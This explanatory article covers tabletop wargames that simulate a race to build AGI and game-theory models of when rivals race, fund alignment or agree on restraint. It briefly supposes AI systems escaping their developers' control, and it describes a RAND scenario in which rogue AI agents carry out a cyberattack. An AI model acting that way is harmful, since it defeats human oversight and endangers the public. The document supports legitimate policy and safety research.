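# When simulated AGI races end in cooperation: alignment funding, negotiated limits and what they show

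## How a simulated AGI race is played

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which people act as decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Armies have used such games to train officers since the late eighteenth century, and businesses, medical schools and governments later adopted them. Since 2017 a small number of researchers have run exercises about a race between states and companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most or all kinds of intellectual work. Players take the roles of presidents, defence ministers and chief executives. When opposing sides play against each other, practitioners call the exercise a wargame, even if no one uses military force.

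A team in such a game has limited researchers, money and attention. It can race by putting everything into more capable systems, fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, or try to negotiate limits with its rivals. Most runs turn into races, but in some, players jointly fund alignment work, pause, or sign an international agreement. When do people in these roles fund alignment or negotiate? And would the same conditions hold between real governments and companies before anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task?

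Success here means a mutual-benefit outcome, one that each side prefers, by its own goals, to what racing would have given it. A treaty alone doesn't guarantee this. If the Chinese team signs a limit on research and the American team then uses the lull to pull ahead, the players have an agreement but no mutual benefit. Two teams that sign nothing, but each fund safety work that the other can use, may both end up better off than if they had raced.

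When a player announces an action, such as a cyberattack on a rival's laboratory, a facilitator decides what happens, using judgement, rules or dice. This step is called adjudication. It matters a lot in games about AGI because nobody has seen the events they simulate, so a facilitator ruling on whether a treaty slowed a company's research has to rely on theory and analogy.

### Where Intelligence Rising came from

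The best-documented exercise of this kind is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a role-play on AI strategy with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Three people played, and the only comment on the result on CSER's web page, *Intelligence Rising*, is that the game "did not end well".

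For about two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could do anything they had the time and imagination for, and the facilitator decided the consequences based on his own understanding of how the world works. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report more than 30 events in the first two years of development, with 3 to 70 participants each. They asked players to be realistic, but also to make roughly one action in ten something they thought only 10% likely. The format let people explore many futures, but it made the runs hard to compare because no two had the same actors or choices.

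The designers developed a structured tabletop version of the game at a five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019. They held a second workshop in February 2020, then moved the game online because of the pandemic and began testing it there that April. In-person play resumed in 2022, with players using laptops or phones for the digital cards.

The main body of evidence is 43 games that three co-designers facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The games usually had 8 to 12 players who knew more about AI than most people do, and they averaged about four and a half hours, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out games that used a "policy tree", a set of ready-made governance options that they introduced in 2023, and they report no significant change to the core rules over the period. The 43 games are therefore much closer to repetitions of one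 exercise than the free-form events were, though facilitators differed somewhat in how they ruled on things such as a government nationalising a company.

### One turn of the game

Four teams play, two as states and two as companies. The briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list them as the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Facilitators can add another company for a larger group, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. In the 2020 version, each team had two characters so that teammates could disagree. Each state had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory.

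A round takes about half an hour and represents two years in the game. According to the slides, players should expect four to six rounds. CSER describes games that span ten to fourteen years, which would mean five to seven rounds at two years each.

Each round opens with negotiation. Teams talk in whatever combinations they like, and in online games much of this happens in parallel video calls and private messages that the facilitator struggles to follow. Players in the free-form games bargained over data, funding, researchers, hardware and software, and the rules of the structured game likewise don't fix what teams may offer one another.

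Each team then chooses two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words. In earlier games, players taxed technology companies or broke them up, lobbied governments, lured researchers from one country to another, spied, and interfered with the supply of AI chips. Teams always have more than two issues to deal with, so the limit forces them to choose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this effect as an attention economy. A president who uses one action on a treaty has only one left for everything else in a two-year period.

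Teams handle research separately. Each team has units of AI "talent" (researchers) and must assign every unit each round, either to basic research or to turning existing knowledge into products and capabilities. Basic research moves a team along a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which. The 2020 tree had many branches. The online version reduced it to two lanes, one for systems that handle language and model the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams advance through numbered levels in each lane.

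Research gives a team more researchers, as well as money and influence to spend on everything else. For example, at an early level of the language lane, a paper on a general language model adds one unit of talent. The same level opens a product, prompt continuation, worth one unit of budget, and a capability, automated propaganda, worth one unit of soft power.

The designers call the fourth and highest level radically transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It comes in two forms. One is AGI, which they define more narrowly than usual, as a single system that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many specialised systems can together do what an AGI could, though none of them is a general agent.

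Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the 2020 rules the facilitator rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and the later slides count a five or a six as a success. If one success is enough, a project with *n* units of talent succeeds with probability

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which comes to 33% for one unit, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. A team can buy better odds by concentrating its people, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Even a well-staffed project can fail for a round, and a small one can get lucky.

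In the first structured version, teams could also keep either their policy actions or their research assignments secret, and the facilitator then resolved them privately. The rules in the slides are slightly stricter on policy and require at least one of the two policy actions to be public.

All four teams commit to their moves before any of them learns what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and narrates the result as world history, and the next round of talks begins from there. When teams write down their moves, they therefore don't know whether the others will keep the promises they made during the negotiation.

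Suppose the American and Chinese teams have agreed that both companies will stop advancing on the language lane for two years. The American team uses one action to announce the deal and spends soft power to bring in other countries. Alphabet's players agreed to this in the meeting but think Tencent will cheat. If they secretly put all three of their units of talent on the next language level, and the facilitator allows it, they have about a 70% chance of reaching it, and the other players need not find out that round. If they keep their word, they must use the talent elsewhere, such as on safety work or a profitable new product, because the rules don't let it sit idle.

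### What the teams keep score of

The facilitator tracks four resources for each team: hard power (military force), soft power (influence and reputation), cyber power and budget. Teams spend these resources to make policy actions succeed, and the results raise or lower their totals. A separate measure covers the state of the world. In the 2020 version this was "world chaos", a catch-all for the damage AI does to everyone, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change. The corresponding measure in the slides is global stability. The online version added "concerns", specific harms from particular uses of AI, which players can try to repair.

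According to the slides, a team wins by keeping one of its four resources three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative technology. The full-turn requirement gives the other teams one turn to respond to the leader. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures. Facilitators decide whether the measures were sufficient with a dice roll called the safety check.

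So all four teams lose together, but only one can win. The slides don't count a treaty in itself as a victory, which makes it harder to say when a game has ended in mutual benefit. To judge that, one has to ask whether each team got what its character wanted. Avin and colleagues did this in their free-form games. After the last turn, the facilitator disclosed all the hidden moves, and the participants judged how well each role had met its own goals. This is closer to the right test than the victory conditions are, although it depends on players judging honestly what a Chinese president or a chief executive would have been content with.

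### Other exercises, and who is at the table

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a second exercise that has been run a substantial number of times. The group is a nonprofit forecasting organization best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and its exercise picks up that story in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than the best people do. China has stolen the system's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. The designers chose this moment because they think major governments will start to consider extreme moves only after it. Players have four hours, and they skip the years of slow build-up that take up most of a game of Intelligence Rising.

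RAND, an American policy research organisation, has been the most prolific organiser. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations, but the published reports cover far fewer. One series, Day After AGI, simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario named Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers a scenario in which rogue AI agents have carried out a cyberattack.

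RAND has also built two games about relations between states. Tsunami, described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), is about national leaders who have to absorb AGI into their economies, armed forces and societies while other countries do the same. Breakwater, introduced in RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), is about preventive attacks, which are cyber or military strikes meant to stop a rival from reaching advanced AI first.

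| Exercise | Organiser | Roles | What players decide | Published runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | US, China, two or more technology companies | Research, policy, agreements, secret moves | 43 structured games; over 30 earlier events |
| AGI tabletop exercise | AI Futures Project | 8–14 people, with governments and a leading US company in play | How to respond once AI speeds up AI research and a rival has a stolen copy | Over 30 |
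| Day After AGI: Two Moonshots | RAND, Predd and colleagues | US national security officials | What to recommend to the president | 6 |
| Day After AGI: Robot Insurgency | RAND, Smith and colleagues | US national security officials | What to recommend to the president | 4 |
| Tsunami | RAND | National leaders | How to develop and deploy AGI amid economic and military pressure | – |
| Breakwater | RAND | US and China as competitors | Whether to attack a rival's AI effort | "Early plays" |

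The roles column matters most for understanding cooperation. In Intelligence Rising, a player who wants a treaty has to persuade another player who wants something different, and who can refuse, ask for more, or sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project's exercise also depends on what rival powers do to each other, and RAND describes Tsunami and Breakwater as being about states that react to one another. Games like these can end with a deal or with the collapse of one.

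A Day After AGI exercise cannot produce a negotiated agreement, because everyone at the table advises the same president. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese programme is part of the scenario, so no participant can accept or reject an American offer. Participants may well recommend an approach to Beijing, and their reasons are useful evidence about how one side of a negotiation decides, but the recommendation shows only that one side wants an agreement. In the terms that Gruetzemacher and colleagues use for wargames, the format is close to a decision game, in which a facilitator gives people a prompt, asks what they would do and discusses their reasons, and the story doesn't depend much on their answers.

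### How often the players race

When rivals face each other, they usually race. Axios quotes the designers of Intelligence Rising as finding that a race dynamic "generally emerges between tech firms". In 2020 Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced systems with every resource they could spare for research, even when they couldn't say what the next advance was worth. Most runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise end with superintelligence, so players rarely stop development, though they could in principle get there under an agreement rather than by racing.

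These are organisers' descriptions of their games rather than tallies of outcomes, and the starting positions also favour a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences, unless those governments act early on regulation or foresight. The AI Futures Project starts its players in a close race, after one side's model has been stolen. The share of runs that become races should therefore not be read as an estimate of how likely a real race is. These starting positions also make the runs that end in cooperation more interesting, because the players had to get out of a race that the designers had set up.

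## The payoffs that make racing or restraint rational

A player who expects her rivals to race can have good reason to race too, even if she would much prefer that nobody did. Her best move depends on how much she values each outcome and what she thinks the others will do. Game theory has two simple models that fit an AI race, and the remedy for racing differs between them.

The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so game theorists say that betrayal "dominates" silence. Yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Even if they promise each other beforehand to stay silent, each still gains by breaking the promise.

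The second is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if not. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. For the United States and China, part of the stag would be the joint prevention of mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict.

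A negotiator in a prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing defection (breaking the agreement). In an assurance game, she only has to convince each side that the other will keep the agreement, though that can still be hard.

### How fear of a shared catastrophe changes the game

In an example with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state gains by racing whatever its rival does (10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, 5 instead of 0 if it races), yet both would get more if both held back.

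Now suppose that racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as the release of a system its developers can't control, which costs each side L. The probability is zero if both hold back, 0.2 if one races and 0.3 if both do. A state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −0.2L |
| Race | 10 − 0.2L | 5 − 0.3L |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only if 10 − 0.2L is more than 6, or L is below 20. If its rival races, it does better by racing only if 5 − 0.3L is more than −0.2L, or L is below 50. So when L is below 20, racing dominates, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 20 and 50, the states are in an assurance game, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Above 50, restraint dominates, and a state should hold back even if its rival races.

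At L = 30 the payoffs are as follows, with State A's first:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| State A races | 4, −6 | −4, −4 |

If both states race, each ends up 10 points worse off than if both had held back. But neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would fall from −4 to −6.

How confident does a state need to be before it holds back? If *q* is the probability it gives to the rival's holding back, restraint is the better bet when

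*q* > (5 − 0.1L) / (1 + 0.1L)

At L = 20, restraint is rational only if the state is certain that its rival will also hold back. At L = 30 it needs to think the chance is better than 50%, and at L = 40 better than 20%. The two sides therefore need less trust in each other as their fear of the catastrophe grows. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) says restraint is rational only if a state is confident that its rival is also constrained. She thinks a pact could provide that confidence without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

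Both states have to believe the danger is great enough to justify restraint, though. If State A puts L at 30 and State B puts it at 10, State B will race whatever State A does, and State A will race too if it knows this.

### Does a second racer make things more dangerous?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models a similar choice. Two countries simultaneously pick either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff *A*, while the other gets a payoff *B* from adopting the technology later. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country at the baseline pace against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both incur a cost *c*,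 which stands for catastrophes such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and it costs *c*. So the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if *c* is the larger.

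Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that the extra chance of winning is worth 12. If *c* is 6, a country gets 70 when both keep to the baseline, 76 when it accelerates alone and 64 when both accelerate. Both end up accelerating, with the same 50% chance of winning that they had at the start. If *c* is 20, accelerating alone yields only 62, so neither has a reason to leave the baseline first.

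But even at *c* = 20, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, because it gains 12 points without increasing the danger. This holds however large *c* gets. In the earlier example, restraint became the best reply to a racing rival when L was above 50, because a second racer raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%. Abraham and colleagues list this kind of added risk among the changes that would alter their game.

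Whether fear alone could stop one side from racing depends on how much danger a second reckless project adds to the first. If the main worry is theft, misuse or accidents, two careless projects are plausibly much worse than one. But if the first uncontrolled system would determine the outcome by itself, the second project may add little danger, and a frightened government could still conclude that it might as well compete.

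AGI always arrives in this model, so restraint means building it more slowly and carefully. The cooperative outcome is therefore closer to the games where players fund alignment research than to a treaty that stops development.

The incentive to race also depends on A − B, the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may be more interested in spreading and using them. A government that expects to do well as a fast adopter has less reason to race. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, second place scores nothing, so players who care mostly about the official score start much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than players who ask what a real president would settle for.

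### Repeated rounds, and a prize that ends the game

Real governments and players in a tabletop exercise choose between racing and restraint more than once. If everyone knows which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, the usual result is that both sides defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. That removes the threat that would have deterred defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Players of Intelligence Rising fall somewhere in between, because they know only roughly how many rounds to expect.

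AGI adds a complication, since its arrival can end the game before anyone retaliates. Abraham and colleagues include this by supposing that in each round there is a probability *p* that nobody reaches AGI. In such a round the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI: C each if both keep to the baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country chooses a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

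((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < C − F

With the earlier numbers and *c* = 6, the second bracket comes to 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, the careful pace must yield only about 0.7 more per round than the fast one. At a 50% chance it must yield 6 more, and at 80%, 24 more. When AGI seems far off, the ordinary benefits of careful development can sustain an agreement. When it seems close, the final prize outweighs nearly everything else, unless the shared cost is large enough to cancel the temptation by itself.

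Abraham and colleagues also consider a strategy in which both countries accelerate permanently once either does. This threat sustains restraint if AGI is distant enough and mutual caution has a higher payoff in the meantime than mutual acceleration. It works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

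Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth in that game, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that a breakthrough might make possible), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable.

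The model by Abraham and colleagues doesn't include sabotage, and the worst thing a country can do in it is speed up. This probably explains some of the difference in tone. If a rival can wreck a project as well as overtake it, more rounds also mean more chances to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reviews an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states would launch preventive attacks on a rival racing to superintelligence. Preventive attacks are also the subject of RAND's Breakwater game.

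Root's last extension adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time through misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation. A 5% chance of catastrophe per round may look tolerable to a president thinking about the next two years, but over five rounds the chance rises to about 23%.

### Is restraint rational already?

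Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is currently the rational choice for each state. In Root's sequence, cooperation becomes possible only at the end.

Root differs from Martin and Kelly on whether the shared danger belongs in the payoffs from the start. Root's first game has growth at stake, and Root adds existential risk only at the last step. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if the expected harm of an unrestrained race already exceeds what a state would gain by getting ahead. In the illustrative example, Root starts with L near zero and raises it later, while Martin and Kelly's claim requires L to be above 20 now.

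Even then, "rational for each state" can mean rational if the rival also holds back, or rational whatever the rival does. If L is between 20 and 50, restraint is rational for a state that expects its rival to hold back, and racing is rational for a state that doesn't. Restraint is rational regardless of the rival's choice only if L is above 50, and the model by Abraham and colleagues has no such threshold. The claim is most defensible if it means that, given enough danger, both states would choose mutual restraint over mutual racing, and neither would then have a reason to resume racing. But that doesn't explain how states already in a race, as players are in most of the exercises, would reach mutual restraint.

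Game theory can't determine how large L is. An official can accept the mathematics and still conclude that her country should race if she thinks that the winner will dominate the world forever and that the risk of losing control is small.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

A laboratory can cut a few corners or many, so in practice it has more options than the two considered so far, racing and holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many corners it will cut.

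Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, as is roughly the case under the victory conditions of Intelligence Rising.

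Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. A higher μ raises it, because skill then counts for more and skimping on precautions for less.

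The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster at μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The directions of these effects are informative, but the percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real governments. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. A working paper described by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy also favours limiting the number of competitors.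 It adds that giving more resources to those that remain may improve safety, because they can then work on safety and capability at once.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. It takes full precautions if the lead is at least *e*, and proportionally fewer if the lead is smaller. Two teams that discover they are level will take almost no precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revisits this result with a later model and finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but take fewer precautions when they learn they are close.

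This need not count against verification, which Abraham and colleagues consider essential. Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector needs to know whether the rival is keeping its promise. An agreement would ideally reveal compliance and as little as possible about capability, but this is difficult if the promise is about capability, such as not training a system beyond a certain level.

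An article in Lawfare says that the closer a high-stakes competition for military technology is, the more sense a truce makes. That is compatible with the finding that close races are the most dangerous. When the rivals are level, an unrestrained race does the most damage, so an agreement is worth the most to both, but a small act of cheating is also most likely to decide who wins.

### When safe behaviour spreads

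All these models assume that the players calculate. The Anh Han and colleagues instead assume that players imitate whoever is doing well, and use evolutionary game theory to work out which behaviour spreads. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 players who meet in pairs to race for a large prize. A safe player pays a small cost at every step and advances at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and advances at a higher speed *s* (not a safety level here), but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A third kind of player starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Players tend to copy the behaviour of more successful players and occasionally try a behaviour at random.

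When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, two thresholds matter for *p*, the probability that an unsafe player loses the prize. Two unsafe players share the prize, as two safe players do, but they get it *s* times faster and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both would do better by being safe if (1 − *p*)*s* is below 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour wins out in the population only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

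For players who gain 50% in speed by ignoring safety, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all players acted safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. Adding teams widens the range that needs regulation, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety and wins. Players who copy their rival's last move don't shift the thresholds in a short race, because the prize is almost lost by the time they respond. They do much better when the prize is distant, which fits Abraham and colleagues' findings on punishment and time.

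When the risk of a setback is below 33%, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome for society as well, because they measure social welfare by the racers' average winnings. That may be reasonable for a product whose failure ruins its maker, but it is hard to accept for AGI. They also tried spreading the setback among the racers, which did not change the thresholds for a short race, but their measure still excludes people outside the race. If a disaster would reach those people, a 30% risk is clearly too high to accept for the sake of speed.

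*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets players commit to acting safely before they race. The commitment holds only if both sides agree. Players who refuse can take risks without punishment, but a player who commits and then behaves unsafely may face a sanction that slows it down. Either the betrayed partner or an outside institution imposes the sanction, and a partner who punishes also loses some speed.

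At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful strategy is to commit to safety, behave safely with partners who have also committed, punish those who break their commitment, and take risks with anyone who refuses to commit. Players who refuse therefore gain no advantage over those who use this strategy. Results are similar when an institution imposes the sanctions. In both versions, commitments reduce unsafe behaviour where it does harm without suppressing risk-taking where it is beneficial in the model. Punishing all unsafe behaviour, including by players who made no commitment, also suppresses the beneficial risk-taking.

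The result depends on how efficient the punishment is. In the favourable case, punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 units and the cheat by a full unit, so an unsafe player at speed 1.5 drops to 0.5 and falls behind everyone who kept the agreement. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some players go on signing commitments they don't intend to keep. In Intelligence Rising, a team that wants to punish a cheat has to use a scarce policy action while the other two teams carry on with their own plans. It also has to discover the cheating before the cheat's last die roll succeeds.

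## Why players fund alignment, and why they often do it late

In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reach radically transformative AI together on the last turn, a pattern Gruetzemacher and colleagues label "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This can happen when a breakthrough in basic research becomes public, because every company with enough researchers can then build on it. The breakthrough may come from one of the teams, or the facilitator may introduce it as an independent discovery. Several teams can also finish together if one steals the leader's research in the final turn.

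Each team that deploys such a system then rolls its own safety check. If any system fails, the story ends badly for everyone. Alphabet's players can do years of careful work, pass their check and still lose because Tencent's system failed. They therefore have a selfish reason to care about the quality of their rival's alignment research. Every additional team that deploys adds another chance of disaster, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues only the winner's system can cause one.

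Players improve their odds by researching safety technologies, which share a technology tree with the discoveries that make AI more capable. But researchers who work on safety can't move the team towards the next level in that round. Facilitators also differ in how they judge the safety of an advanced system, so the same amount of research can improve the odds by different amounts. The numbers in the following example are invented.

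### Three teams and one ending

Suppose three teams deploy on the last turn. Each values a good ending at 100 and a bad one at 0, and each has an 80% chance of passing its check, independently of the others. The ending is good only if all three pass, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so each team's expected value is 51.2.

Now one team spends 12 on alignment research that only it can use, which raises its own chance of passing to 95%. The joint chance rises to 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.608. The improvement is worth 9.6 to the team, less than the 12 it spent. The other two teams also gain 9.6 each and pay nothing.

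If all three teams spend 12, the joint chance is 0.857. Each team then expects 73.7 after paying, which is 22.5 more than if nobody had paid. No team gains by stopping alone, because it would save 12 but the joint chance would fall to 0.722, which lowers its expected payoff by 13.5.

| Other teams that pay | Joint chance if this team doesn't pay | Joint chance if it does | What paying is worth to it |
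|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.608 | 9.6 |
| One | 0.608 | 0.722 | 11.4 |
| Two | 0.722 | 0.857 | 13.5 |

A team's research is worth more when the other systems are safer, because passing its own check doesn't help a team if another team fails. At a cost of 12, a team should pay only if it expects both others to pay, which makes this an assurance game. If the research costs less than 9.6, a team should pay whatever the others do. If it costs more than 13.5, a team does better not to pay, even if both others do. Yet at any cost up to 34.5, all three would be better off if they all paid than if none did.

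Publishing the research changes the calculation. Suppose one team pays 12 and publishes results that raise every team's chance to 95%. The joint chance is again 0.857, and the team that paid expects 73.7 instead of 51.2, even though its rivals contributed nothing. The team still comes out slightly ahead, with 51.9, even if the research raises its own chance to 95% but the other two teams' chances only from 80% to 82%.

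Each team would still prefer another team to fund the research, because a team that gets the published results for free has an expected payoff of 85.7. If the three teams decide separately and funding from one is enough, there is an equilibrium in which each team funds the research about 41% of the time and nobody does about one time in five. Players of Intelligence Rising can talk beforehand, which should help, but they can also argue about who should fund the research until it is too late for it to be useful.

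The checks may not be independent, since teams that rely on the same methods can have the same blind spot. In the extreme case, all three systems face the same hidden problem, and the group does only as well as its least safe member. The joint chance then starts at 80%. Private research by one team is worth nothing, because the other two systems are still at 80%. Publishing is worth 15 to the team that spends 12. Sharing results is therefore still worthwhile when the checks aren't independent, though the gain is much smaller.

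### What players did about safety

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that somebody championed safety in almost every game. This isn't surprising given who was playing. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk, and the organisers found most other groups by word of mouth in similar circles. The presence of an advocate is therefore less informative than what happened to safety during the games.

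Technology companies spend a fair amount of the negotiations trying to convince both their own government and the rival one that AI and its safety are important. Some also assign researchers to safety projects, at times in coordination with another company. By the middle of the game, players tend to set up joint organisations. These can be safety collaborations across the American industry or partnerships between a government and a company to build more capable systems, so their existence doesn't show that members are restraining AI development.

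Companies aiming for radically transformative AI also often try to avoid paying for safety alone by persuading governments to invest, or to organise investment by everyone. This makes sense in the three-team example, where a company gets back 9.6 for every 12 it spends. It would lose by paying alone, but should welcome a government that gets all three companies to pay.

But a company that only wanted a free ride would make the same case to the government. Axios quotes the designers as finding that firms stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. A government could test a company's sincerity by checking what its researchers are working on. But companies can do research in secret, so the government may see only the projects the company chooses to show.

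In some games, governments took strong action on safety in the first few turns and then moved on to other goals. Governments get only two policy actions per round, so the problems that new AI products keep causing easily displace older ones. Some government players were still dealing with misinformation when companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think real governments could become complacent in the same way and might return to safety only after a "warning shot", such as an alarming accident. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that safety can sometimes remain a priority if a government treats it as part of national security.

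Companies racing for the most advanced systems tend to leave safety until the end. They put most of their researchers into basic research, in public or in secret, to unlock the next level sooner. Once they are close, they rush to assign people to the safety technologies still missing, and encourage other teams to do the same, while they prepare to deploy.

Working on capabilities before safety can make sense. Successful research brings in more researchers, so a team that starts with capabilities may have more people to work on safety later. If the team never reaches the last level, it also avoids the cost of making a system safe.

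But research can fail, and a team that waits until the last round gets only one attempt. Suppose it has six units of talent and lacks two safety technologies, and that safety research follows the same dice rules as other research. If it puts three units on each technology, it has a 70% chance of getting each one and about a 50% chance of getting both. If it had also done this in the previous round, its chance of having both would be about 83%. It would need twelve units to match that in a single round.

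Late research is also less likely to help rivals. Players move simultaneously, so a rival may commit to deploying its system in the same round that the results come out, before it can use them. A team that wants to improve its rivals' odds by publishing has to do the work at least a round earlier, when the danger seems further away and its researchers could still help it take the lead.

### No team held back a finished system

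Facilitators offered teams the option of delaying deployment in almost all games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns. In a few games, players agreed to slow development or to develop the technology jointly, so they weren't opposed to delay in principle.

Doubts about whether AGI was safe could be considerable. Avin and colleagues describe a free-form game in Cambridge in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game's timeline ended in 2035 with reports that someone had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

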